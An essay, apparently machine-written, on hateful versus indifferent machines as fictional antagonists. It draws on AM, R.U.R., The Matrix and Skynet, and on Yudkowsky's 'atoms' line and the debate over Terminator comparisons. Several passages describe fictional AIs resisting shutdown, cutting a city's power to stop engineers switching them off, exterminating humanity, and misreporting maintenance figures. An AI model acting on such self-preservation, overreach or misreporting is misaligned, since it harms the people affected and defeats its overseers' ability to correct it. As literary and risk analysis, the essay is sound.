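# Hateful and indifferent machines as fictional antagonists

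## What separates a hateful machine from an indifferent one

Artificial intelligence is a common antagonist in popular fiction. An antagonist opposes the main character's aims, but it need not be wicked or even a person. The machines of film and science fiction often are wicked, and they resent, despise or rise against the people who built them. Writers on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, describe another kind of enemy, a machine that gives human life no weight and destroys people while pursuing some goal.

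Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) features a hateful machine, a computer called AM that has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it tortures. "LET ME TELL YOU HOW MUCH I'VE COME TO HATE YOU," it tells them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, described an indifferent machine in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008): "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you ..."

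AM goes on to describe how strongly it hates humans, whereas Yudkowsky's machine feels nothing. In a speech that the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde quotes in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM says it has 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that the word "hate" engraved on every nanoangstrom of them would not equal one billionth of the hate it feels for humans at that instant.

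### Where the line about atoms comes from

Yudkowsky wrote the sentence about two years before it was published. In the draft of his chapter, dated August 31 (Yudkowsky, 2006), it begins "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". The version printed in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) shortens this to "neither hates you, nor loves you" and changes "atoms which it can use" to "atoms that it can use". Both versions include "made out of atoms".

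The wording that caught on is the draft's, often without the word "out", which doesn't change the meaning. Weidenfeld & Nicolson (2019) printed "made of atoms" in the blurb for a book that took its title from the line, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted it the same way in *Book Review*. Yudkowsky has varied the line himself. In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduced, the machine is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It does not hate you, but your atoms could be made into paperclips, "so leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost". In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky mentioned love before hate.

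*The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), by the British journalist Tom Chivers, is about the rationalists, the community of bloggers and researchers in which Yudkowsky is a leading figure, and their fear of AI. It came out on June 13, 2019. Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, had published a notice under the same title in April, with a passage in which Chivers credits the rationalists with making AI a mainstream worry. His agents, Janklow & Nesbit, present the book as a correction to films and novels in which machines learn to feel. It is hard to say how much the book added to the line's fame, since Aaronson could already call it an aphorism. The book's title uses only six words of the line, and they sound like good news because they leave out the threat, which is in the half about the atoms.

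### Malice, resentment, rebellion and indifference

"Hatred" is too loose a word for sorting machines, because it runs together several motives that can occur separately.

Malice is wanting someone to suffer or die for its own sake, strongly enough to give something up to bring it about. Resentment is anger at whoever one holds responsible for a wrong or for being kept down. Rebellion is refusing the authority of a master who made the rebel or forced it to serve. A robot that walks out of the factory and never harms anyone has rebelled without malice. A servant may resent an employer for thirty years and still obey every order, and a sadist can be malicious without resenting anyone. AM combines malice with resentment. It hates people because they gave it a mind and left it trapped, as Ower points out in *Manacle-Forged Minds*, a critical comparison of AM with the computer Hal.

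Indifference means giving another's welfare no weight, for or against, when choosing what to do. This is stricter than the everyday sense. A man whose neighbours call him indifferent will still brake for a child in the road, so he gives the child's life some weight, probably a great deal, whereas the child's welfare has no effect on the weather. Yudkowsky draws a similar comparison in the conclusion of his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, where he describes nature as indifferent, with "a neutrality that often seems indistinguishable from outright hostility".

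The machine in the atoms line can act without feelings because it is an optimizer, a system that picks whichever available action scores highest on some goal. Writing about AM in Scientific American, Martinez-Conde suggests that people act because they seek pleasure and avoid pain, so a conscious machine with no emotions might never feel like doing anything, including wiping out humanity. She may be right about a machine that has a mind and nothing else. Yudkowsky used a wider notion, the "optimization process", which includes natural selection. He wrote that selection isn't friendly, "nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". It has shaped and killed off species without having a mind.

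An indifferent optimizer can harm people instrumentally or as a side effect. Instrumental harm serves the machine's goal, by using people as material or removing them as a threat, while a side effect plays no part in achieving it. The test is whether the machine would lose anything if the victims somehow came through unhurt. A machine that needed their atoms would lose that material, but one whose factories merely overheated the air would lose nothing.

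The atoms line describes instrumental harm. Aaronson takes it to mean that humans would go extinct as a "byproduct", which is closer to a side effect, and compares this to what people did to mammoths, moas, gorillas and rhinos. His examples include both kinds of harm. People killed moas for food and kill rhinos for their horns, while gorillas lose their forest to farmers who may never have seen one.

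### A weight on human welfare

A little arithmetic puts care, indifference and malice on one scale. Suppose a machine gives every available action a score:

score = G + w × H

Suppose a machine scores each possible action as G + wH and takes the one with the highest score. G is how far the action advances the machine's own goal, H is how well people fare under it, and w is the weight the machine puts on human welfare. If w is above zero, the machine cares about people. If w is exactly zero, H drops out of the sum and the machine is indifferent. If w is below zero, the machine is malicious, because people's suffering raises the score.

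In this example, a machine makes paperclips, G is the number of tonnes it makes, and H falls by one for each person who dies. The machine can make 100 tonnes and harm nobody. An alternative plan would kill 1,000 people, and the table shows what the machine does if that plan yields slightly more than 100 tonnes and if it yields less.

| Weight w | Alternative: 101 tonnes, 1,000 deaths | Alternative: 95 tonnes, 1,000 deaths |
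|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (care) | Spares them | Spares them |
| 0.0005 (faint care) | Kills them | Spares them |
| 0 (indifference) | Kills them | Spares them |
| −0.01 (malice) | Kills them | Kills them |

An indifferent machine that counts only paperclips will kill a thousand people to make 101 tonnes instead of 100. It will reject a plan that kills people but makes only 95 tonnes. A malicious machine that values the deaths as much as 10 tonnes of paperclips scores that plan at 95 + 10 = 105, so it gives up five tonnes by choosing it over a harmless plan that makes 100.

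That gives a practical test for malice, which is whether the machine would give something up to hurt people. Killing alone is weak evidence. In the middle column, indifference, malice and slight concern for people all look the same, because a machine that counts a thousand deaths as a loss of half a tonne will still accept them to gain a whole tonne.

A machine's willingness to take losses in order to kill people is evidence of hatred only if it does not expect to recover those losses. A machine without malice may use up much of what it has to kill people who would otherwise do it more damage later. A single number w, for the weight a machine gives to people's welfare, also oversimplifies most characters, since a resentful machine may have a negative w for the people it blames and a positive one for everybody else. Rebellion does not indicate w, because a machine can refuse orders at any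 value of w, even out of concern for the people giving them.

AM is clearly a hateful machine. It keeps five people alive indefinitely, devises ways to torment them, and gets nothing from them except their pain.

### One power cut, told five times

A story might have a machine that controls a regional electricity grid cut the power to a city in January. The heating fails, the water pumps stop, the hospitals run out of generator fuel on the third day, and four thousand people die. The death toll is the same in every version below, so it doesn't reveal the machine's motive, but nearly everything else in the story changes. Ower makes a similar point about Hal, whose rigid response to its difficulties could prove "as malign in its results as deliberately willed transgression".

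If the machine is hateful, it waits for the coldest night of the month, because more people will die. When engineers rig up a line from the next region, it drops what it was doing to cut that too, although the city can no longer harm it. Pleading is useless and may make things worse, since it is part of what the machine wants. The characters can hide, hold out, escape or destroy the machine.

A machine that seeks revenge needs a past in which it was mistreated. For example, the grid company might have restarted the machine every night for ten years, wiping its memory, though it had asked them to stop. Now the machine cuts power first to the suburb where the directors live, and explains why. It leaves one street lit because a technician who once argued on its behalf lives there. The guilty party in this story may be human, and part of the audience will side with the machine by the second act.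 An apology, a confession or an offer of release could matter. The machine still passes the test for malice while its anger lasts, but only towards the people it blames.

A machine might instead cut a city's power because engineers there plan to shut it down and their control room can't send the command without electricity. The machine is removing a threat, though to the residents this looks much like hatred, because it studies the engineers, anticipates them and blocks every repair. The residents' cold homes are of no use to it. If the engineers could prove that they had given up the means to shut it down, it would have no further reason to fight them. It would also have no reason to restore the power unless that served its goal, and a writer who has it do so anyway has made it slightly kind. The plot becomes a strategic contest in which the humans matter to the machine because they are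 dangerous.

In the version where the machine seizes a resource, it competes with the city's people for electricity, which it wants to run more computers. This case fits two of the definitions. The city's loss of power is instrumental harm because it serves the machine's goal, but the deaths that follow do nothing for the machine and are strictly a side effect. (The atoms line avoids this complication because the people themselves are the resource.) The conflict now comes from scarcity, which can end. If an engineer offers the same amount of electricity from a dam upriver, on slightly better terms, the machine accepts and the city survives. The malicious and vengeful machines would refuse the offer, even though refusing would leave them worse off. The machine that feared a shutdown would also refuse, but only because it was never after electricity.

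The last case is the unnoticed side effect. The company has told the machine to reduce wear on its transformers, and because idle transformers wear more slowly than busy ones, the machine cuts the city's power. Four thousand people die, but the machine receives no record of the deaths and keeps reporting excellent maintenance figures. For much of this story the characters may not know that they have an antagonist, so the plot is an investigation in which they suspect a storm, sabotage or each other. When they work it out, they can try telling the machine, and its response will show what kind of machine it is. If w is well above zero, it was only ignorant and will turn the power back on, perhaps with something like horror, but if w is zero, it will leave the power off even after learning of the deaths.

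### Menace and conflict

Audiences want menace and conflict from an antagonist. Menace is the audience's sense that something can and may do serious harm to characters they care about. Conflict is a clash in which one party can get what it wants only if another does not. An antagonist can be menacing without being in conflict with its victims. A machine that needs a city's electricity is in conflict with the city as long as there is only one supply. A machine that is about to cut the city's power to spare its transformers may not be, if another maintenance plan would work as well and keep the lights on. It is still menacing, at least to an audience that knows what it is about to do.

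Neither definition mentions hatred. Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume doesn't mention it either when it describes a suitable opponent, using Nick Bostrom's idea of a "good story". The opponent must be strong enough to create tension but weak enough to lose in the last chapters, so a story can set Goliath against David but not against a fruit fly. This condition concerns only strength, so an indifferent machine could meet or fail it as easily as a hateful one.

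But it is the audience that feels the menace, and audiences tend to anthropomorphise, or attribute human feelings and motives to things that are not human. Yudkowsky gives the example of Agent Smith, a program in *The Matrix* (1999) who is cool and blank until he interrogates a prisoner, when his face shows ordinary human disgust. He also describes a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gave people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When the subjects retold the stories or answered questions about them, they slipped into treating Uncomp as much more like a person, with a person's limits. The study was about attention and location, so it does not show that people would also read hatred into Uncomp. But it suggests that a writer who sets a machine's w at zero cannot count on readers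 to see the machine as indifferent.

The definitions alone cannot show which depends on malice, menace or conflict, and which an indifferent machine can supply just as well.

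## Machines that resent, despise and rebel

### How the robots in R.U.R. come to hate

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921), the play that introduced the word "robot", takes place on an island where a company makes workers from artificial flesh and ships them around the world. By the last act, the robots have killed every human but one. Yet in the opening scene they resent nothing. Domin, the general manager, offers to have his typist Sulla cut open to prove to a visitor that she is a robot, and Sulla does not object. She says she does not understand dying and knows only that she would "cease to move".

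The visitor, Helena Glory, has come to free the robots on behalf of a League of Humanity. The managers don't mind, since hundreds of would-be saviours have already preached to the robots, who haven't even laughed. But every so often a robot goes silent, grinds its teeth or smashes whatever it is holding. The managers call this "robot cramp", put it down to a production fault and scrap the robot, while Helena thinks it is a sign of a soul.

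Ten years later, a newspaper reports that robot troops have massacred more than 700,000 people on a commander's orders. When workers rose up and began smashing the robots, somebody armed the robots so they could defend themselves, and governments then turned them into soldiers.

Meanwhile Dr Gall, the head of research, has secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more like people. Helena, now Domin's wife, had begged him to. She feared that the robots might start to hate people, and thought they couldn't hate so much if they were a little more human. Gall confesses in the second act that he mainly changed their "level of irritability". He believes that this made them aware of their strength and that they now hate all mankind. Domin tells Helena that nobody could hate man as much as man.

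Radius, one of the altered robots, works in the library and has what Helena calls the biggest brain in the world. After he smashes some of the factory's moulds, Gall checks his pupils, jabs his hand with a needle and decides that this was perhaps "some kind of rage or defiance" rather than a cramp. Radius tells Helena that he will not work for people because they merely give orders and say words nobody needs. This sounds more like contempt than resentment, since he names no injury when she asks whether anyone has harmed him. He says he wants no master. Helena promises that nobody would give him orders, then suggests a post in charge of other robots, but he asks for more each time and finally says he wishes "to be the master of people".

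While the robots surround the house, the characters argue over whether Gall's alteration caused the revolt. Gall blames himself. Busman, the commercial director, calculates that only about one robot in a million was altered, which he thinks has practically no significance. He believes the managers made too many robots, and that a revolt was bound to happen once robots were stronger than people. Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), in the version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, opens with a synopsis that sides with Gall, on the grounds that a few hundred altered robots are "enough to make ringleaders". The plot gives this some support, since Radius leads the attack and Gall's best robot, Damon, went to a firm in Le Havre, where the robots founded their first union. But most of the followers are the old model, which has no passions at all according to the company's own psychologist.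 Robots of that model killed 700,000 people because a commander told them to. They may be obeying Radius in the same way, and if so, most of the robots that wipe out humanity don't hate anyone.

The robots express hatred in their leaflet, calling man a parasite and "the blight of the universe". They ask people for nothing, not even an apology, and order other robots to kill every man and woman, keep the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work.

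After the massacre, the robots' machines produce only lumps of bloody meat, and the robots realise they will die out. The one human left is Alquist, a builder whom Radius spared because he "works with his hands like a robot". A committee of robots orders him to hand over the formula for making robots, offers him any price and threatens to kill him. He doesn't have it, because Helena burned both copies. When he asks why they destroyed mankind, they answer that they wanted to become people. Damon tells him to read the history books, which taught them that being like people means killing and dominating. Another robot declares "We are their sons!" and says that the voice inside them that wishes to live is a human voice.

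### AM's anger

AM, the computer in Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", draws killing out for as long as it can, whereas the robots kill people quickly and with no visible pleasure. AM grew out of computers that the great powers had built to run a world war too complicated for people to manage. Ted, the narrator and one of its five prisoners, says AM is aggrieved because it is trapped with a creative mind and nothing to do with it. AM killed almost the entire human race in a rage, but was still just as trapped.

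Ted's second explanation, quoted in Scientific American, is that all machines have always felt an "innate loathing" for their soft makers. This fits poorly with his first explanation, because AM would not need a grievance if every machine loathed people from the start. Ted is also unreliable, as he insists too strongly that AM has left his mind alone.

AM keeps the five alive because it wants revenge and has nobody else left to punish. LitCharts' *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream Summary* begins in their 109th year inside the machine, when the group sees what looks like the corpse of their companion Gorrister hanging above them, until Gorrister himself walks up and looks at it too. Later they trek to ice caverns in search of canned food and find it, but AM has provided nothing to open the cans with. Ted realizes that death is the only way out, and he and Ellen kill the other three with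 spears of ice before he kills her. Furious, AM turns Ted into a soft, slow creature that cannot harm itself.

Aristotle's distinction between anger and hatred fits this ending. He draws it in Book II, chapter 4 of the *Rhetoric*, his handbook on persuasion from the fourth century BC. Anger comes from an offence against oneself and is directed at a particular person. It is painful, and time can cure it. Hatred needs no personal offence, can take in a whole class of people, such as thieves, and does not heal. Their aims also differ, though malice covers both. An angry man wants the offender to suffer and to feel it, whereas a man who hates wants his enemy not to exist and doesn't care whether he feels anything.

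By this standard AM is angry, even though it calls its feeling hate. A machine that wanted people not to exist would have killed the last five more than a century earlier, and would have been glad when Ted helped kill the other four. AM treats those deaths as a loss because the dead can't know that they are being punished. It doesn't fit the account of anger completely, since 109 years have cured nothing and the five suffer as samples of a species, not for any particular wrong they did AM. The robots' leaflet in *R.U.R.* is much closer to Aristotle's hatred, because in it the robots condemn a whole class and call for its extermination without caring whether the dead understand why.

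### Agent Smith and the system he serves

In *The Matrix* (1999) the machines have already won. They grow human beings in pods and draw power from their bodies, while a simulated world keeps the prisoners' minds occupied. The harm is instrumental and requires no ill will, since the machines would lose their power supply if everyone walked free. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, tells a captured rebel, Morpheus, that the first version was a perfect world in which nobody suffered. Human minds rejected it, and whole "crops" of people died, so the machines replaced it with a copy of the late twentieth century, probably to protect their power supply.

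In The Matrix, Agent Smith has a personal loathing of humans that isn't part of the system's business. While interrogating Morpheus, he calls humanity a virus. He then sends the other agents out of the room, and has to take out the earpiece that connects him to them before he can say the rest. He tells Morpheus that he can't stand the simulation or the smell of people, that he fears it has infected him, and that he has to get out. He expects to be free to leave once the machines have destroyed Zion, the last free human city. When the other agents come back, they ask what he was doing.

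Smith's disgust doesn't quite match either of Aristotle's categories, anger and hatred. He condemns a whole species, as a hater does, but he is in obvious pain, which Aristotle associates with anger. Above all he wants to get away from humans, and he might be content to leave, whereas AM could never let its victims go.

*The Second Renaissance* (2003), a pair of short animated films from the *Animatrix* collection, tells the history of the machines in *The Matrix*. Humans build robots as servants and mistreat them. One robot, B1-66ER, kills its owner, who was about to have it destroyed, and tells the court that it did not want to die. The court rejects its defence, and the authorities order the destruction of every robot of its kind. Robots and human sympathisers march in protest, and the authorities crush the protests. The surviving machines found their own country, Zero One, which makes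 better and cheaper goods than anyone else. Human governments blockade it, reject its application to join the United Nations and finally attack it with nuclear weapons. When that fails, they black out the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines start using human bodies for power instead.

This makes it harder to see the pods as mere engineering. The machines had asked for recognition and offered peace, and they turned to conquest only after humans bombed them. But a history of mistreatment doesn't prove that resentment still drives the system. By the time of the 1999 film, it may be using people as a power source simply because it needs power, and Smith is the only machine on screen who seems bothered by them.

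### What a motive gives the dramatist

Resentment gives a writer a past for the story to uncover, and it can divide the audience, as B1-66ER's plea does. It also gives the machine something to say to whoever it thinks has wronged it, so Radius climbs on a barricade to announce that the era of man is over, and AM addresses its prisoners in capital letters.

A machine's speeches are more effective when it has a face. Gall, looking down at the silent crowd of robots outside the house, says the company made a crucial mistake by giving them such similar faces. A hundred thousand identical faces are frightening, but no one can play a scene with them, and Čapek soon has Helena recognise Radius in the crowd. Smith's speech works largely because the audience sees his blank face begin to show emotion.

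An aggrieved enemy might also make peace. Zero One sends ambassadors to the United Nations, and the robots who exterminated humanity later plead with Alquist as the heirs of the people they killed. *R.U.R.* finishes with a kind of reconciliation. Two of Gall's robots, Primus and a second Helena, each offer to die on the dissecting table in the other's place, and Alquist sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve.

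The makers of a resentful machine can also feel guilty. In much of the second act of *R.U.R.*, the besieged humans argue about whose fault the revolt is. Alquist blames science, himself and everybody else, Gall and Helena compete to take the blame, and Busman remarks that people usually console themselves by looking for a culprit. The makers of an indifferent machine could have the same argument, since they would have got bystanders killed, but if the machine is resentful, its makers may have wronged it too.

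*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article from the Singularity Institute, gives another reason why writers like a reluctant servant. If humans have to force a machine to obey against its nature, the breakdown of that control provides a ready-made plot.

### Yudkowsky's case against the resentful machine

The same article complains that Hollywood's machines are hostile in human ways, right down to the speeches they make to the defiant hero. The full argument is in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which calls the idea of a burning, resentful rebellion by machines "outright silly". It goes roughly like this:

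1. An emotion such as resentment is a complex adaptation with many working parts, and complex adaptations don't turn up in source code by accident.
2. Humans have this one because, for millions of years, tribal politics helped decide who got the food and the best mates. It paid to notice exploitation, to resent low status and to replace the chief when a chance came.
3. A machine has no such ancestors.
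4. A machine that goes wrong might therefore do terrible things to people, but it would not burn with resentment while doing them.

Yudkowsky explains the prediction about speeches by imagining four equally able people who want to be chief. The first openly wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and promises to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve, and sincerely but wrongly believes he would do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about it. The tribe has no reason to back the first, the second has nothing special to offer, and people are good at spotting liars, so the third wins. Over many generations, this favours people who honestly believe that their own rise is good for everybody, and who say so. A machine without that history would have no urge to justify itself. Even one trying to exterminate humanity would not announce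 that people, "like the dinosaur, have become obsolete. Guaranteed." Smith says something very close to this when he compares humans to the dinosaur and tells Morpheus that they have had their time.

The argument also applies to anger, which in Aristotle's account starts with an offence. Yudkowsky points out that a machine would have to work out a great deal before it could recognise one. If someone punched a young AI in the nose, it might conclude only that it had better not stand there next time. A slightly more experienced one might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should occasionally punch itself in the nose. To hit back, it would have to understand that the attacker meant to hurt it and that retaliation might discourage the next attack. It would then be hitting back as a means to an end, and would stop if something else worked better.

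I find no fault with the second premise that matters here, but the word "Guaranteed" claims too much, even on the argument's own terms.

A machine that can hit back as a means to an end can also make a speech for the same reason, if the speech would frighten people or win some of them over. Yudkowsky himself concedes in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, and might just as easily burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. Such a machine would not need tribal ancestors to behave this way. Language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of human text, have produced hostile speeches.

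Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the 2006 draft, where he remarked on the human disgust on Smith's face. People in every known culture show disgust with the same expression because they inherit the same machinery, which a program would not inherit. He added that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

The novelist Peter Watts (2012), in *Pursuant to Last Post's Comment Thread about Machine Suffering*, has a similar doubt about Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. Skynet has no limbic system, the part of the brain that Watts associates with fear, so he doesn't believe it would fear for its life as an evolved animal would. He makes an exception for a machine that copies a human brain in detail, because a good copy would also have wants and needs. The third premise fails here again, this time because the machine draws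 on human brains rather than human books. In a comment under the post, a reader, Ray Pullar, explained why such doubts won't change the stories much. He wrote that science fiction has required rebellion since *Frankenstein*, and that a superintelligence that meekly took orders would seem like "just an enhanced calculator".

### Robots as workers

Yudkowsky traces the rogue machine to older tales, in which a djinn resents taking orders and twists its master's wishes, or a golem follows instructions so literally that it polishes the dishes as thin as paper. He jokes that none of the authors ever met a real djinn. They had met servants, though, and a story about a resentful djinn or robot may really be about servants.

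There is a strong case for reading *R.U.R.* as a play about human workers. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and the synopsis in Capek's English edition translates it as "worker". Domin says that the best worker is the cheapest one. The robots' leaflet opens with "Robots of the world!", which echoes the *Communist Manifesto*, and Radius spares Alquist because he belongs, in effect, to the working class. When Domin thinks that the revolt has failed, he plans to build a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language. He wants to train them to hate the robots from other factories so that they can never organise. The plan makes more sense as satire of how employers and governments keep workers divided than as a forecast about artificial minds. *The Second Renaissance* can be read in a similar way. Its protest is called the Million Machine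 March, after the Million Man March of 1995, and B1-66ER's name looks like "Bigger", the first name of the young Black man on trial for murder in Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*.

If that is what these works are about, it is a weak criticism that real machines would lack the emotions of an oppressed class. The defence works less well for Ellison's line about the loathing that all machines feel, which is a claim about machines. It also doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's complaint that Hollywood has trained people to worry about the wrong things, since a play can be right about workers and still mislead its audience about what a dangerous machine would be like. Čapek is more careful here than most of his successors. His robots start out with no resentment, and Gall has to alter them before Radius can defy anyone.

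## Whether Skynet hates anyone, and what fictional machines want

Skynet, the military computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, is probably the most famous dangerous AI in fiction. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) cites interviews about AI with 22 people who had come to watch a human play a machine at Go. Most described science fiction films, and their examples included Skynet. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) mentions a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator*. A real incident in July 2026 was nicknamed "Skynet Day". The first two films give Skynet a motive other than hatred, although it is a stock example of a machine that hates humanity.

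### Skynet's motive in the first two films

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese explains why Skynet attacked humanity. He is a soldier who has travelled back from 2029 to protect Sarah Connor, the future mother of the human resistance's leader. He tells her that the defence computers got smart, that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and that it decided on extermination in a microsecond. He doesn't mention a grudge or cruelty. However, his account is hearsay, because he grew up in the ruins after the war.

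In *Terminator 2* (1991), the account comes from a better-placed source, a robot from Skynet's own army that the resistance has reprogrammed. It says that Skynet takes over strategic defence, learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware on August 29, 1997. The people in charge panic, which is the only emotion in the account, and try to shut it down, and "Skynet fights back". The robot adds that Skynet fired its missiles at Russia because it knew the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies in America.

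Skynet's harm is instrumental, of the kind that removes a threat. Skynet is much like a grid computer that cuts a city's power to stop the engineers there from shutting it down. If Skynet's victims had been unhurt, it would have been worse off, because they could have tried again to shut it down.

The plot of the 1984 film also fits self-defence better than revenge. If Skynet were angry in Aristotle's sense, it would want John Connor, the man who beat it, to suffer and to know why. By 2029 the resistance has smashed Skynet's defences and won the war, and Reese says that killing Connor then would have made no difference. Skynet can undo its defeat only if Connor is never born, so it sends a killer back to 1984 to target his future mother, a waitress who has never heard of Skynet.

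Hatred in Aristotle's sense, a simple wish to be rid of people, is harder to rule out because it would look much like Skynet's campaign of self-defence. We could tell the two apart if we knew whether Skynet would keep killing people who could never threaten it again, even at a loss to itself, but neither film shows this. The closest evidence is Reese's memory of the camps, where the machines kept some prisoners alive to load corpses into the disposal units. Skynet was using those people as labour, whereas AM keeps its five prisoners only to make them suffer.

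The films also don't explain why Skynet wants to survive, and Watts doubted that a computer with no limbic system would. Viewers can supply a reason that doesn't involve fear, since a computer in charge of defending a country can't do that once somebody switches it off. But the scripts simply assume that a self-aware machine will fight for its life.

Skynet is more talkative in later instalments, and arguably more spiteful. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009) it takes on a dead scientist's face and tells Marcus Wright, a man it has rebuilt as half machine, how he has unknowingly served its plan. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015) an actor plays Skynet, which complains to the heroes that they won't accept its existence. In the comic-book series *Terminator Salvation: The Final Battle* (2013–14) Skynet learns from a human serial killer, so some of the malice there comes from a human. These versions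 are much closer to the speechmaking machines that Yudkowsky ridiculed in 2001.

### A pursuer without pity or anger

The robot that Skynet sends after Sarah Connor did not choose the war, and its motives may differ from Skynet's. Reese warns her that it "doesn't feel pity, or remorse, or fear" and will not stop until she is dead. He doesn't mention anger, but the robot never shows any.

The Terminator knows little about its target except her name and the city she lives in, so it finds the Sarah Connors in the phone book and starts killing them in order. Each murder is instrumental because it raises the chance that the right woman is dead. When the robot needs a tanker truck, it kills the driver, then tells his companion to get out and lets him run. The companion is neither useful nor in the way, so the robot has no reason to hurt him, though a malicious machine would have done so anyway.

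The T-1000, the newer model in the second film, shows no malice even when it tortures Sarah. It drives a spike through her shoulder, says it knows this hurts, and tells her to call her son, John. It hurts her only because a scream might bring him within reach, whereas AM would have hurt her for the sake of the pain.

Yudkowsky noticed this coldness in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he also called resentful rebellion silly. He wrote that the enemy machines in the first two films "don't have enough personality to be Evil Hollywood AIs". He was more critical of the friendly robot in *Terminator 2*, which in the cinema version picks up human behaviour just by being around humans. In a deleted scene, John flips a switch on the robot's chip that allows it to learn, then tells it to act more like a person. Yudkowsky thought the shorter film was better but the longer one made more sense, because the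 robot changes by following an instruction.

Viewers may still sense hatred, perhaps partly because the robot is so prominent. The film critic Jason Boyd remarks that Skynet is technically the real threat, but that audiences remember the machine with Arnold Schwarzenegger's face. In *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, he says the film gives the apocalypse a target. A killer that chases one woman for an hour and a half seems to have something against her, even if it would stop as soon as its orders changed.

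### The argument over the comparison

People who write about the dangers of AI have often stressed that they do not mean anything like *The Terminator*. In March 2021, Matt Yglesias, host of the policy podcast *The Weeds*, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether that was for real. Piper answered that such films had damaged work on AI risk because people pictured armed robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and so dismissed the subject as ridiculous.

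The writer Sam Harris had taken a similar line in a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky. Harris called it a "cartoon fear" that AIs would become spontaneously malicious, and described armies of malicious robots as the *Terminator* version of it. Yudkowsky joked that everyone was tired of journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible was suggesting that computer chips would break the laws of physics to acquire a desire to be nasty to humans. Yudkowsky objected to both the pictures and the idea, but only Harris tied the idea to the films, so Yudkowsky did not contradict what he had written in 2001.

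In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, skluug, collected these remarks in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and argued that they were wrong about the films. The post quotes the explanations of Skynet's motive from both films and points out that the second explanation comes from the clip Yglesias played for Piper. Skynet attacks because people threaten it, which is roughly what many AI researchers fear from a real system. According to skluug, the critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, where Agent Smith makes an impassioned speech against humanity.

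Nothing in the passages from either film supports "deep loathing", so skluug is right about the motive. But Harris spoke of machines that spontaneously turn malicious, and "spontaneous" fits part of the story, even if "malicious" doesn't. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 one morning and has a will to live, with no explanation for either. The films give a reason for its violence but not for its wants, and Yudkowsky demanded in the same conversation that everything should have a cause.

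In the post, skluug also answers objections unrelated to hatred, agreeing that the time travel is absurd but arguing that people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* are asking about the extermination. The films also show a roughly fair fight, in which the machines never do anything very clever, but skluug thinks this difference makes the real danger "worse than Terminator", not less like it.

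skluug's post also criticises a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, whose headline said that an AI disaster would be creepier than the film. Matthews described Skynet as a machine humans built to slaughter people. He also summarised a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuasion. Christiano had meant influence over resources of every kind, including the military, and commented that this part of his scenario "really is more like Terminator". Someone who appears to be Matthews replied under the post, admitting that he had not seen the film for a while.

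Readers of the post were less impressed by its claim that denying the resemblance is dishonest. Several of them accepted skluug's reading of Skynet but still thought the comparison did harm. Many messages reach busy people who decide in a few seconds whether an idea deserves their time. Machine-learning engineers and policy staff, who tend to be practical, may assume that anyone who mentions the film got the worry from it. "AI risk" also covers biased algorithms and mass surveillance, which are nothing like *The Terminator*. The films also present androids as the danger and let humans beat them in gunfights, so a viewer could conclude that not building robot soldiers would be enough to prevent the danger.

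Boyd's figures support the complaint about happy endings. Of the 157 AI films in his final table, 56 involve no threat of catastrophe. People avert the threat in 81 of the others and fail in 20. Elsewhere the article gives the number of films as 61, but in either case the machines usually lose.

In a later post, skluug conceded that the charge of dishonesty had been too idealistic and that the robots were a gap in the argument. The rest of the disagreement was largely about audiences. skluug argued that governments will not spend serious money on the problem unless ordinary voters understand it, and that most voters will never hear the full technical case. A famous film gives them something to picture, but few people know what to imagine when they hear that AI will be like Philip Morris, the cigarette company that Piper had offered as a better comparison. One reader reported that mentioning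 *The Terminator* made the danger feel more real to people, who had no trouble setting the time travel aside. The same reader had repeated many of the usual complaints about Skynet before first watching *Terminator 2*, and was embarrassed to find out what it was about.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on the subject, takes a position between the two camps. It grants that in the films Skynet tries to exterminate humanity as a means to an end and resists being shut down. It adds that many people in the field still dislike the comparison because popular culture sees Skynet as malicious rather than merely amoral. If so, Piper may have been right about what her listeners would imagine, even though she was wrong about the script.

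Nobody in the exchange had measured that. One reader proposed testing different messages on real audiences, and another doubted that focus groups would help. A recent Hungarian literature review, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, finds that science fiction gives people a frame for thinking about AI, but that its effect on non-specialists is complex and depends heavily on context.

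### What a language model found in 783 works

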